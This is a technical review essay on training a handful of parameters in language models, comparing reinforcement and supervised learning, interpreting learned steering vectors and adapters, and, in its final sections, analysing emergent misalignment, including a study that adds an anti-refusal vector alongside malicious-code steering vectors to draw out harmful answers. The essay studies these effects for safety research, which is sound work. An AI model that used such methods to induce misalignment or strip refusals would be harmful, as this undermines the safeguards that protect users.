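Morris and colleagues attribute the difference between supervised training and reinforcement learning to the information each supplies. A written solution contains the mathematics, along with a choice of words, a layout and an order of steps. The supervised loss counts every token, so it doesn't separate the details that matter from those that don't. A reward of 1 or 0 supplies at most one bit per answer, and only about whether the answer is right. Wording that doesn't affect correctness appears in both right and wrong answers, so its contributions to the gradient tend to cancel over many samples.

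The second half of this argument, about cancellation, is plausible, but the small amount of information in the rewards can't explain why 13 parameters are enough. Thirteen 16-bit parameters hold 208 bits. Training on 7,500 problems, with four answers to each and three passes through the data, produces 90,000 rewards, each carrying at most one bit. If 91 percent of the answers are right, each reward carries about 0.44 bits, for a total of about 39,000 bits, nearly 200 times what the adapter can hold.

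The adapter's 13 numbers hold 208 bits, or about 0.03 bits for each of the 7,500 training problems, so it can't have memorised the answers. Supervised training can't fit every detail of the solutions into 13 numbers either, so it finds the setting that makes the solutions most probable overall. Suppose one setting makes the model copy a terse layout and lowers the loss by 0.10 per token, while another makes it more careful with arithmetic and lowers the loss by 0.01. Supervised training will learn the terse layout, even if this makes the model worse at arithmetic, while reinforcement learning will learn the careful arithmetic. With millions of parameters, supervised training could learn both, which would explain why the gap closes as the update grows.

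Another result from Morris and colleagues also suggests that storage isn't the constraint. At the same total size in bytes, 32-bit parameters worked better than twice as many 16-bit ones, so extra precision helped more than extra parameters.

Bayesian optimisation tests more directly how much reward information is enough, because the only information it uses from the training problems is how many the model solved. Each trial used 256 answers, so its count had 257 possible values, or about 8 bits. When Kulkarni and colleagues trained one to four parameters in models with 7 to 8 billion, the method passed GRPO's final greedy accuracy after about 2,000 answers on average, not counting the initial trials, while a typical GRPO run used 101,000. Those 2,000 answers came from about eight trials, which supplied at most about 64 bits. This is good evidence that the useful part of the reward signal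 can be tiny, although GRPO's gains in these runs averaged only about 1 point.

### Supervised training can also need few parameters

Training in a very small subspace began with supervised learning. In 2018, Li, Farkhoor, Liu and Yosinski froze a network's initial weights θ₀ and trained only a short vector z, with the weights set to

θ = θ₀ + Pz,

where P is a fixed random matrix. They called the smallest length of z that reached 90 percent of normal performance the intrinsic dimension of the task. For a network with about 200,000 weights that recognises handwritten digits, it was about 750.

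Aghajanyan, Gupta and Zettlemoyer applied the method to pretrained language models in 2020. With only 200 trained numbers, RoBERTa reached 90 percent of full fine-tuning's performance at judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. They also found that larger pretrained models tended to have a lower intrinsic dimension. TinyLoRA differs mainly in that it restricts updates to the strongest singular directions of each matrix, while the earlier method used random directions in the space of all weights.

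The 2020 result supports the idea that the target matters more than the training method. Judging sentence pairs is supervised learning, but each label is one bit, like a reward, and there is no wording to imitate. The steering vectors trained on risky choices in earlier experiments also support it, because their training answers had one thing in common and a vector of a few thousand numbers was enough to learn it. That size is also within the range that Morris and colleagues' factor of 100 to 1,000 implies for supervised training on mathematics.

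### Longer answers, existing skills and the model's own text

Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already has the knowledge needed for GSM8K and that training only has to change the style of its answers, particularly by making them longer. A few parameters could plausibly make a model write more, and longer answers often accompany better scores. In Zeng and colleagues' experiments with full training, answers grew longer in nine of ten base models. DeepSeek-Math-7B went from about 300 tokens per answer to over 1,200, and its average score rose from 11.3 to 29.2.

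But a model can improve without giving longer answers. Of the ten models, only Qwen2.5-Math-7B did so, and its average score rose from 37.2 to 59.5. It is also one of the models that respond best to TinyLoRA, which raised its sampled MATH-500 score by 21.7 points with 256 parameters. Longer answers also aren't always better. Mistral-7B's answers grew partly because the model filled them with incoherent text until it reached the length limit.

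Existing skills are a better explanation for Qwen. Zeng and colleagues used GPT-4o to label four behaviours in the models' answers: backtracking, verification, setting subgoals and enumerating cases. Qwen2.5-7B showed them from the start, and training changed them little. In Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Math-7B, enumeration and verification became three to four times as common. In Mistral-Small-24B, verification and backtracking rose from almost nothing to about half of the answers. A model that already checks its work needs a smaller adjustment than one that rarely does.

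Reinforcement learning also trains on text the model wrote itself. The model already assigns this text a fairly high probability, so none of the update goes into imitating someone else's style. A good test would be to train 13 parameters by supervised learning on the model's own correct answers. If this worked as well as reinforcement learning, the source of the text would be the explanation. If it did worse, the contrast with wrong answers would matter too.

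The closest evidence comes from larger adapters and full training, and it suggests that including wrong solutions and using the model's own solutions both matter. In Akgül and colleagues' LoRA experiments, training on only the model's own correct solutions gave about half the gain of training on its correct and wrong solutions together. Zeng and colleagues, who used full training, found that first imitating high-quality solutions from elsewhere improved a base model quickly but left it with a lower score after reinforcement learning than if it had skipped that step. They attribute this to the model making less varied attempts.

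### Larger models and other families

Morris and colleagues found that larger Qwen models need fewer trained parameters to come within 95 percent of full fine-tuning's performance, and they expect that training a handful will be enough for many tasks in models with trillions of parameters. Part of this trend may be a ceiling effect. According to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report*, the Instruct models score 91.6 percent on GSM8K at 7 billion parameters, 94.8 at 14 billion and 95.9 at 32 billion before this fine-tuning. If the threshold is 95 percent of the final score, rather than 95 percent of the improvement from training, the largest models could pass it without any further training.

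Base models have more room to improve, and they also show a size effect. When Kulkarni and colleagues trained base models on MATH with 16 trainable parameters, the sampled MATH-500 score rose by 14.8 points for Qwen2.5-7B and by 1.1 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. But it rose by 9.0 points for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which is the same size as the smaller model and has had extra training on mathematics. Prior exposure to mathematics therefore seems to matter at least as much as size.

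The difference between model families is even larger. Morris and colleagues estimate that Llama needs about ten times as many parameters as Qwen for the same performance. Llama barely improved on GSM8K with fewer than five parameters and needed about 500 to reach 85 percent. That may not be much of a gain, since the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* gives 84.5 percent for the untrained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In Kulkarni and colleagues' tests, training up to four parameters raised the scores of the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B by at most 1.9 points.

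One cause could be a lack of usable rewards, because GRPO gets no gradient from a problem when all attempts at it get the same reward. Early in training, this happened with 90 percent of problems for Llama and 97 percent for DeepSeek-7B, whose attempts succeeded only 3 and 1 percent of the time, but with only 35 percent for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Bayesian optimisation uses every attempt and still found almost no improvement for Llama, so the lack of gradients isn't the whole explanation. Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that TinyLoRA's subspace contains little that helps these models.

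The training problems may also have been too hard. Kulkarni and colleagues trained these three models on levels 3 to 5 of MATH, and Zeng and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning fails when the problems are too difficult for the base model. Zeng and colleagues raised Llama-3.1-8B from 39.7 to 79.2 percent on GSM8K when they trained every weight, matched the problems' difficulty to the model's ability and drew eight attempts per problem instead of four, so the model had plenty of room to improve. A fair comparison of model families would train each model on problems it solves at about the same rate as the other models solve theirs. It would also test them all on unseen problems, because Qwen may have seen some of the current ones.

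## What do the learned reasoning vectors do inside the model?

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii and colleagues studied learned reasoning vectors one layer at a time. A vector trained at the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B mostly makes the model begin its answer with "To", and adding that word by hand gives about three quarters of the accuracy gain. Vectors at earlier layers do more, and their effects are harder to trace. Ward and colleagues studied a rank-one adapter trained on reasoning transcripts and found activations that respond to particular words and symbols.

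### One vector at one layer

In their bias-only experiments, Sinii and colleagues had trained one vector per layer and matched full training on most models. But vectors trained together adapt to one another, so it is hard to tell what each one does. For *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, they trained a vector at a single layer with everything else frozen, and repeated this for each layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each training step used 16 answers to each of 128 competition problems. Layer numbers start at 0, so the last layer is 27 in Qwen and 31 in Llama.

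The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks with greedy decoding.

| What they trained | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.8 | 21.5 |
| Vector at the last layer | 38.7 | 21.6 |
| Vector at the second-to-last layer | 39.6 | 23.1 |
| Best vector at a single layer | 43.9 (layer 15) | 26.6 (layer 10) |
| One vector at every layer | 42.6 | 25.8 |
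| All weights | 46.0 | 28.4 |

The best single vector scored slightly higher than the full set of vectors, one at every layer, but choosing the best of 28 or 32 results on the test favours lucky scores. With sampling at temperature 1, no single vector matched the full set. Sinii and colleagues suggest that a single vector can target the right mechanism but can't make the model's choices certain enough. This fits the TinyLoRA results, where much of the gain from training a few parameters came from making the model's choices less random.

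### The last layer and the first word

Only a normalisation step and the output vocabulary matrix come after the last layer, so a vector added there can only raise the scores of some tokens relative to others. It can't change what earlier layers compute about the problem. Under the logit lens, the token closest to Qwen's last-layer vector was "To" (cosine similarity 0.37).

Sinii and colleagues measured how the vector changed each token's probability on 1,000 training problems. The probability of "To" again rose the most, mainly at the first token of the answer, even though the vector is the same at every position.

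This fits the earlier conjecture that a constant vector changes the text only where the top scores are close. Several openings are plausible at the start of an answer, but in the middle of a sentence one word usually scores much higher than the rest. An increase in the score of "To" that raises its probability from 20 to 65 percent at the start of an answer would raise it only from 0.01 to 0.07 percent where another word is that dominant.

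Sinii and colleagues then added "To" to the end of each prompt and let the untrained model continue. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points with both greedy decoding and sampling, about 75 percent of the gain from the last-layer vector. Training every weight raised the greedy score by 21.2 points, about twice as much as adding the word.

This shows that the word alone is enough for a gain of that size. It doesn't quite show that the vector gets three quarters of its gain through the word, because the vector may also help in other ways that overlap with it. Applying the vector only after the first token would separate those other effects from the effect of the word. It is also unclear why "To" helps. It may help because it often begins sentences that lead into a worked solution, such as "To find the area, we first compute the radius".

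The pattern is weaker in Llama. The last-layer vector's closest tokens were "final" and "Step", with cosines of only 0.12 and 0.11, and it mainly promoted "Step" at the start of the answer. The vector raised the sampled score from 11.7 to 14.7 percent and left the greedy score almost unchanged. Putting "Step" at the end of the prompt raised both scores and gave a higher greedy score than the vector did. Sinii and colleagues suggest that the vector also disturbs later tokens because it stays active after the first one. The same two words ranked highest when they trained on a different problem set, open-s1.

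### The second-to-last layer

A vector added at the end of the second-to-last layer passes through one more layer, where it can affect both the attention and the MLP. To find out which part matters, Sinii and colleagues took the vector they had trained at layer 26 of Qwen and added it at later points instead.

| Where the vector enters | What can still respond to it | Accuracy in Qwen |
|---|---|---|
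| Before the last layer, as in training | Attention, MLP and output scores | Full gain |
| After the last layer's attention | MLP and output scores | Over half of the gain |
| After the last layer's MLP | Output scores only | Similar to the last-layer vector |

The difference between the bottom two rows comes from the MLP. The difference between the top two comes from attention, but not from changes in where the model attends. As noted in the discussion of value biases, adding the vector to the values of a single head closed this gap. A constant added to the values comes out of attention unchanged, so adding a vector after attention should have the same effect. Sinii and colleagues tested this by training a new vector directly after the attention step, and it reached 38.8 percent with sampling, matching the original.

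The retrained vector shows that this level of accuracy doesn't require new attention patterns. The evidence that the original vector doesn't change attention patterns is less complete, because the test changed the queries or keys of one head at a time and could miss an effect that needs several heads together.

Llama may have such an effect. Its vector kept about 70 percent of its gain when it was added after attention, and no single head accounted for the rest. But a vector trained after attention again did about as well as the original (19.9 percent compared with 20.1). Either attention hardly matters for this vector, or several heads contribute something that a retrained vector can replace.

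*What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) reports similar results for vectors that change whether a model refuses requests. These vectors act on attention mainly through the value and output matrices and largely bypass the queries and keys. Freezing all attention scores during steering reduced performance by only 8.83 percent across three model families.

In individual answers, Qwen's layer-26 vector promoted three kinds of token: "To" at the start, as the last-layer vector did; words about the process of solving, such as "calculations" over "solution"; and symbols that structure the text, such as line breaks and the marker that opens a Python comment. Sinii and colleagues think the process words may stop the model from finishing too early, and that the symbols may help it reason inside code. They didn't repeat the prefix experiment for these tokens, so it's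 uncertain how much each contributes to accuracy.

### Early vectors don't turn into later ones

Vectors trained at many layers reach similar scores, so the network might transform an early vector into a later one. For example, the vector added at layer 5 would become similar to the vector trained at layer 15 by the time it reaches that layer.

In Qwen, the shifts caused by the layer-0 and layer-14 vectors were closer to the vector of the next layer than to that of layer 25. The shift from the layer-0 vector had an average cosine of 0.31 with layer 1's vector, 0.14 with layer 7's and 0.02 with layer 25's. For the shift from the layer-14 vector, the average cosine was 0.53 with layer 15's vector and 0.05 with layer 25's.

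Two vectors with a low cosine can still do the same thing. Jacob and Turner reported in 2024 finding more than 800 mutually orthogonal vectors that all made a model write code. Sinii and colleagues therefore trained further vectors at layers 14 and 15, each orthogonal to the ones before it. Each new vector did worse than the last, so the directions for reasoning don't seem to be freely interchangeable.

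They conclude that vectors at different layers rely on different mechanisms. At the end of the network, however, the vectors from layers 0 to 26 produced similar average shifts, with pairwise cosines of at least 0.75. The last-layer vector's shift had a cosine of only about 0.21 with the others. The earlier vectors affect the middle layers differently, but on average they change the final scores in much the same direction. Adding the average shift from an early vector as a constant at a later layer would test more directly whether the differences in the middle layers matter.

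An earlier version of the study also tested pairs of separately trained vectors together. In Qwen, vectors from neighbouring layers often interfered with each other, while pairs from distant layers tended to help. The layer-25 vector combined with the one from layer 14 or 16 nearly matched the full set of 28. This suggests that vectors at different layers have different effects. The pattern was much weaker in Llama, where many pairs were neutral or harmful.

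### Moving vectors to a related model

Sinii and colleagues also took complete sets of vectors, one for each layer, from one model and added them to another of the same family and size. They measured the result as a normalised gain:

(score with the other model's vectors − score without vectors) / (score with its own vectors − score without vectors).

A value of 1 means the borrowed vectors work as well as the model's own, and a negative value means they harm performance. The values ranged from −0.34 to 0.94.

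| Model that receives the vectors | No vectors | Vectors from base | Vectors from Instruct | Vectors from Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.5 | 22.7 | 9.0 | 7.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 13.4 | 23.2 | 23.8 | 16.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 11.3 | 19.5 | 16.1 | 34.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.0 | 36.4 | 20.8 | 30.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 35.8 | 37.5 | 38.9 | 34.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 14.3 | 23.4 | 15.8 | 42.8 |
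| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.9 | 9.2 | 3.2 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 3.3 | 17.0 | 21.8 | – |

The 0.94 is for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with the base model's vectors. The −0.34 is a drop of only one point, from 35.8 to 34.8. It looks large because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gains only 3.1 points from its own vectors.

Vectors transferred better from base to Instruct models than from Instruct to base, where the normalised gain was 0.28 to 0.38. This may be because base models have to learn things that Instruct models already do, such as laying out an answer, so vectors trained on Instruct models don't provide them.

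Sinii and colleagues take the results as a sign that later fine-tuning largely preserves the directions. This seems too strong, since only four of the 14 transfers gave more than half of the gain from the model's own vectors. The Llama results also depend on the chat template, the fixed text around the user's question. In the table, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct uses the base model's template and rises from 3.3 to 17.0 percent. With the template from the main experiments, it scored 11.8 percent without vectors and 11.7 percent with the base model's vectors, so nothing transferred. More than half of the apparent gain in the table therefore only brings the model up to its score without vectors under the other template.

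### A rank-one adapter trained on transcripts

Ward and colleagues trained their rank-one adapter for Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct to imitate DeepSeek R1's transcripts, without reinforcement learning. The adapter has 448 components, 192 in the MLPs and 256 in attention. The table shows the published scores converted to numbers of problems solved.

| Benchmark | Problems | Base model | Rank-one adapter | Full fine-tuning | Recovery |
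|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 7 | 15 | 18 | 73% |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 417 | 455 | 461 | 86% |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 97 | 115 | 117 | 90% |

The AIME figure is the least certain, because solving one more or one fewer problem would change the recovery by 9 percentage points. On GPQA, the adapter and full fine-tuning differ by two questions, well within sampling error. The results support the claim that the adapter recovers most of the gain, but they don't show that recovery differs between benchmarks.

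### Reading the 448 signals

Ward and colleagues recorded all 448 adapter activations over the training transcripts. For each adapter component, they gave a language model the 64 passages with the strongest activations. The language model wrote a short description of what the passages had in common and judged whether it fitted all of them. For comparison, they did the same with 60 hidden units from each MLP of the original model.

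By this test, the adapter activations were about as easy to interpret as ordinary hidden units, but they were more likely to respond to answers, problem instructions, mathematical symbols and the language of reasoning. Besides the component for "Wait", Ward and colleagues show one that responds to single-letter variables and exponents and another that responds to the numbers that mark positions in molecule names.

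The judging model rated only 22 percent of the adapter components as cleanly interpretable. This may be because each component serves several purposes, so that only combinations of components have a clear meaning. To look for such combinations, Ward and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a dictionary of patterns and reconstructs each set of 448 numbers from a few of them, here 16 per token on average. The dictionary had 3,584 entries, about 2,000 of which were ever used. The judging model rated 62 percent of these as cleanly interpretable and another 22 percent as broad but consistent. Examples include "Hmm" as a sign of hesitation, "is" as an equals sign in definitions, the formula for the volume of a sphere, and the word "closed" in topology.

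The increase from 22 to 62 percent is weaker evidence about the adapter than it looks, because an autoencoder can find clear patterns in any 448 numbers that vary with the text. A pattern for the volume of a sphere probably reflects the subject of the transcripts more than anything the model learned about reasoning. Training the same autoencoder on 448 ordinary hidden units would give a baseline. Ward and colleagues also suspect that automated descriptions often miss a component's true role.

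Activations also show when a component acts but not what effect it has, which depends on its write vector and on the later layers. A component that responds to "Wait" might make the model more likely to reconsider, or it might affect something else that tends to follow the word.

### Switching parts off

Ward and colleagues tested the adapter's effects more directly by removing one component or one layer of it at a time and measuring the change in the model's output probabilities. Among the 64 layers, layers 44, 45, 46 and 62 mattered most. MLP components mattered more than attention components, and those on the gate matrix had the largest average effect.

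This makes the adapter harder to describe as a collection of steering vectors, because the gate matrix is one of the matrices where a change to the weights is not equivalent to steering.

They also removed all the attention components together, then all the MLP components, and reran the benchmarks. The percentages are the share of the adapter's gain that remained.

| Benchmark | MLP components only | Attention components only |
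|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 50% | −38% |
| MATH-500 | 87% | 13% |
| GPQA Diamond | 28% | 17% |

The MLP components did better on all three benchmarks, but neither half kept much of the gain on GPQA, so the two seem to depend on each other there. The −38 percent corresponds to 4 AIME problems instead of the base model's 7, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The components were also trained together, so removing half of them may do more damage than leaving that half out from the start, and an adapter trained only on the MLPs might recover more of the gain than the MLP components kept here.

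Steering with the adapter's directions gave no clear result. Ward and colleagues had to use more than 50 times the normal activation to get a noticeable effect, and the model then tended to write "Wait" and backtrack. The directions may carry a signal for backtracking, or this may be how the model reacts to any large disturbance. Each direction normally acts together with 447 others, so a weak effect from one of them isn't surprising. But without a clear effect, the descriptions of individual components are still based only on correlations.

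### A constant push or token-specific signals

The two studies describe the learned vectors differently partly because they used different tools. A constant vector pushes every token the same way, so any selectivity has to come from the softmax or later layers. An adapter's activation can vary from token to token, so recording it will always show variation, whether or not the model's accuracy depends on it. The studies also differ in model, size and training method.

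In a closer comparison, reported in the earlier version of *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii and colleagues trained a rank-one adapter on the down matrix of a single layer, using the same reinforcement learning as for the vectors. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the adapter beat a constant vector at the same layer, whichever layer was used. In any of the first 20 layers, the single adapter also matched vectors trained in all layers together. The adapter has about six times as many trained parameters as a constant vector, so its advantage may not come only from varying how much of the vector it adds.

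The adapter's activations followed solution steps and formatting in early layers, and the reasoning itself in later layers. At layer 15, they were positive on words such as "when" and "which" within the reasoning, and negative on words such as "therefore" in the instructions and the final answer. So the adapter pushes the residual stream in opposite directions in different parts of the text, which a constant vector can't do. This suggests that training does learn token-specific signals if the update can vary by token, and that restricting the update to a constant vector removes them.

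The vectors in the middle layers are the least well explained. Qwen's layer-15 vector scored 5 points higher than its last-layer vector with greedy decoding, and its influence passes through 12 more layers, so it probably does more than favor certain opening words. Sinii and colleagues call how these vectors work an open problem. Their explanation of the last two layers also fits Llama much less well than Qwen.

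It is unclear whether the variation in the 448-part adapter's activations matters. Gröger and colleagues found that replacing LoRA outputs with their averages kept 85 percent of the improvement on their tasks. The same test on Ward and colleagues' adapter would fix each of the 448 activations at its average and rerun the three benchmarks. If most of the gain survived, the readable signals would be largely incidental to it. If the gain disappeared, researchers could look for an explanation in those signals.

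## Why can one small adapter change behaviour so broadly?

A small adapter can change behaviour broadly because its output feeds into computations the base model already has. If many later steps respond to the same direction, a change along it alters answers on many subjects, including ones absent from the training data. The best-studied case is emergent misalignment, the spread of harmful behaviour from narrow training to unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025 in models trained to write insecure code. Later experiments showed that a single direction can either spread the harm or confine it to one subject, so the adapter's size alone doesn't determine how broadly behaviour changes.

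### Misalignment from a single rank-one adapter

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with one rank-one adapter on the down-projection matrix of a middle layer. The adapter adds about 19,000 trained parameters to a model with more than 14 billion.

In the usual test, the model answers eight open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A language model then scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence score matters because a damaged model can also produce alarming text. Turner and colleagues trained models on harmful advice in ordinary language instead of code, and their misaligned models answered coherently 99 percent of the time, compared with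 67 percent in earlier work.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect with a rank-one adapter on the same model, then alternated between training it on harmful and safe financial advice. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and further harmful training no longer affected the model. But the safe answers were much longer than the harmful ones. When they matched the lengths, the model became misaligned again after harmful training resumed, so the apparent recovery had depended on the style of the data.

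### A sudden turn during training

Turner and colleagues also report a phase transition, a term from physics for an abrupt change such as freezing. Over a short stretch of training, the write vector turns in a new direction, and the model's behaviour changes at about the same time. To detect such a turn at step t, Rao and colleagues follow them in comparing the vector v at that step with its values five steps earlier and five steps later:

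cos(v_{t−5} − v_t, v_{t+5} − v_t).

The result is −1 if the vector keeps moving in a straight line and 1 if it goes back the way it came. If it moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (1, 1), the path turns at a right angle, so the result is 0.

This measures how sharply the write vector's path turns, which can be much more than the vector itself rotates. If a write vector grows along the first axis to (10, 0) and then moves to (10, 1), its path turns by 90 degrees, but the vector rotates by only about 6 degrees. A spike in the measure therefore doesn't establish that the adapter has started writing in a new direction.

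When Rao and colleagues first trained the rank-one adapter on harmful advice, they found a spike near step 200. In later rounds of training, the measure rose and fell in waves whether the model was becoming more or less aligned, and they found no consistent link with behaviour. However, their comparison of the first spike with misalignment is flawed because the misalignment scores came from a different run, which used rank-32 adapters on all the matrices. Only the first round repeats the original conditions, since the later rounds started from an adapter that was already trained. The first round gives some support for the turn in the weights, but the evidence for a link to behaviour still comes mainly from the original experiments.

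### A narrow solution also exists

Soligo, Turner and colleagues tested whether a model can learn to give harmful advice on one subject and behave normally elsewhere. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, presented at ICLR 2026, they report that it can, if training also penalises changes on other subjects:

loss = (loss on the harmful examples) + β · (KL divergence on other subjects).

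KL divergence measures how far the model's token probabilities have moved from the original model's, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The divergence is zero if the probabilities stay the same, and 0.37 if the probabilities of two possible tokens move from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.5 each.

The narrow behaviour has its own direction, so a single vector is enough to express it. Limited capacity therefore can't explain why ordinary training produces the general behaviour instead. Soligo and colleagues compared the narrow and general solutions in three ways.

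The first is the loss on the harmful examples, which was lower for the general solution. This comparison has to account for the vectors' lengths, because a longer vector usually has a larger effect. If a general vector of length 10 and a narrow one of length 15 reach the same loss, the general vector is more efficient because it needs a smaller change.

The general solution was more stable than the narrow one, meaning that its loss rose less when noise disturbed it. For example, if both solutions started at a loss of 1.2, the same amount of noise might raise it to 1.25 for the general solution and 1.4 for the narrow one. Because training is itself noisy, it is more likely to settle on a solution where small disturbances raise the loss only slightly.

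The third comparison was on ordinary text of the kind used in pretraining. The general direction changed the model's predictions on this text more than the other direction did, which suggests that the model already uses the general direction for many purposes.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a narrower solution without adding a penalty. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on harmful financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, then looked for pairs of runs where one had both a lower training loss and better alignment on other subjects. The largest such differences shrank as they tested more answers, as expected from sampling noise. In most of their experiments across models and datasets, a lower training loss went with more misalignment on other subjects.

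These results fit the idea that the general solution is easier to find. They aren't evidence against a narrow one, because a different schedule only changes the route training takes. None of the schedules trained the model to keep its behaviour the same on other subjects.

### Why training would favour the general direction

The proposed mechanism depends on how much each direction changes behaviour per unit of length. Suppose moving one unit along a general direction u raises the log-probability of the harmful training answers by 2, while moving one unit along a perpendicular, narrow direction n raises it by 1. Raising it by 4 then takes a vector of length 2 along u or length 4 along n.

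Gradient descent starts with no change and first moves along the gradient, 2u + n, where u is the general direction and n the narrow one. The part along u accounts for four fifths of the improvement. The shortest vector that raises the log-probability by 4 is 1.6u + 0.8n, which has length 1.8. Training would therefore learn a mixture dominated by the general direction. On an unrelated question, the narrow part may do nothing, but the general part still pushes towards harmful answers. A strong enough penalty for changing behaviour on other subjects rules out u, and a vector along n alone must be more than twice as long to raise the log-probability by the same amount.

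The mechanism depends on the base model already having a direction like u. In 2025, OpenAI researchers found a candidate in GPT-4o, a "misaligned persona" feature that existed before the harmful training and could be adjusted to increase or reduce misaligned behaviour. Pretraining text contains many malicious characters, and representing what their answers have in common would help a model predict that text.

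Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, describe the persona direction as a shortcut that lowers the training loss. They tested this with inoculation, where the training prompts already call for the bad behaviour. Because the prompt supplies the general tendency, learning it reduces the loss little further. Inoculation cut the share of misaligned answers after training on insecure code from 4.75 percent to zero. Drake and Eberstadt also measured how relevant the persona direction was to the loss for four training sets, and these measurements correctly ranked the sets by how much broad misalignment they caused. A random ranking would be correct 1 time in 24, or about 4 percent of the time.

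Drake and Eberstadt also found that steering a model away from the persona direction while training it on bad medical advice raised broad misalignment from about 24 percent to about 50 percent. The increase occurred in all three training runs, and steering along random directions didn't produce it. This seems to conflict with the mechanism, and they conclude that the persona is only part of a more distributed solution for this kind of data. But if the steering was off during testing, there is a simpler explanation. Training would have had to shift the weights further towards the persona to offset the steering, and that extra shift would have remained when the steering stopped. On that reading, the result supports the idea that training tends to move the model in this direction.

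### A vector trained on one example

If a general direction is easy to find, very little data should be enough. Dunefsky (2025), in *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too*, trained four steering vectors for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, each on a single example. Gradient descent adjusted each vector to make a different piece of malicious code more probable as the continuation of a programming request. He then added the vectors while the model answered the eight open questions. Because the model often refused to answer with these vectors alone, he also added a second vector that reduces refusals.

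The steered model gave far more harmful answers than the original. When he asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the word "suppress" appeared in 3 to 19 of the first 100 answers, depending on the vector. It appeared in none of the answers from the original model or from the model with only the anti-refusal vector. But the anti-refusal vector accounts for some of the other changes. In answers about gender roles, "nurturing" appeared 26 times in 100 with that vector alone, compared with 2 to 33 times when it was combined with the malicious-code vectors.

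We should expect a vector trained on one prompt to affect unrelated ones, because the software adds it to every prompt. It is more informative that, at moderate strength, the vector produced answers that were harmful in ways suited to each question, when it could have filled them with code or turned them into nonsense.

At higher strengths, words about hacking became more common and words about general misalignment less so. Dunefsky offers the very speculative hypothesis that the model reconciles the vector with the question. On this account, only the general part of a weak vector's meaning fits a question about ruling the world, while a strong vector overrides the question. Similarly, Cao and colleagues found that their vectors from narrowly fine-tuned models degraded the text when they were too strong.

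Fine-tuning, by contrast, seems to need varied examples. One of the discoverers of emergent misalignment commented on the post that their experiments had required diverse training data, and suggested that fine-tuning on few examples lets a model memorise them. A single vector has much less capacity to memorise examples. Dunefsky agreed that training only a vector acts as strong regularisation, a constraint that makes less general solutions harder to learn.

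A vector is too small to memorise much, but it can still express a narrow behaviour when training penalises changes elsewhere. The effect also depends on the training data. Dunefsky saw no sign of emergent misalignment when the target code was less obviously malicious, perhaps because the model didn't recognise it as harmful. His four vectors had only modest cosine similarity to one another, so one example doesn't identify a unique direction.

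### How far the misalignment spreads

Harmful training can affect a model's behaviour broadly but unevenly. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that the effect weakens with distance from the training data. They tested 822 user prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. They measured each prompt's distance as 1 minus the cosine similarity between the original model's activation on that prompt and its average activation on the training prompts. After harmful training, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the original models.

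This correlation is somewhat inflated, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores in groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best layer. For three of the four datasets, the closer prompts were also more open-ended, and open-ended prompts leave more room for a harmful answer. This wasn't true of the insecure code dataset, so open-endedness can't fully explain the correlation.

They also compared trained models with models prompted to be evil. In four models, the average correlation was −0.75 after training on insecure code and −0.08 with the prompt. Training and prompting can both make a model give harmful answers on many subjects, but they don't spread the harm in the same way.

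A rank-one adapter can produce this pattern even if its write vector is fully general. Its activation a · x will often be larger on inputs that resemble the training data, so the adapter adds more of the harmful direction on those inputs. The later layers could also respond more strongly to the same added vector on some subjects than on others. Li and colleagues didn't test constant steering vectors in the comparison, which could have separated these two causes.

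### The size and position of the update

If training found the general direction mainly because the update was small, larger updates should confine the behaviour better. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, tested this by comparing the rate of unsafe answers on the training subject, p_in, with the rate on another subject, p_out. The two rates followed an approximately straight line after a transformation:

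Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p_in),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes 1. The slope β measures how quickly unsafe answers on the other subject increase as the model learns the training task. With α = −1 and β = 0.5, for example, rates of 50 and 84 percent on the training subject correspond to 16 and 31 percent on the other. With β = 1, the second figure would be 50 percent.

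The size of the update made little difference to the slope. For Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, LoRA at various ranks and full fine-tuning gave slopes within 0.13 of one another on each of five subjects. Varying the weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights during training, changed the slopes by no more than 0.13. So for harmful advice, the behaviour can spread without a strong limit on the update. The preference for efficient directions may hold at any rank, because gradient descent always starts from no change and moves fastest where the loss falls most steeply.

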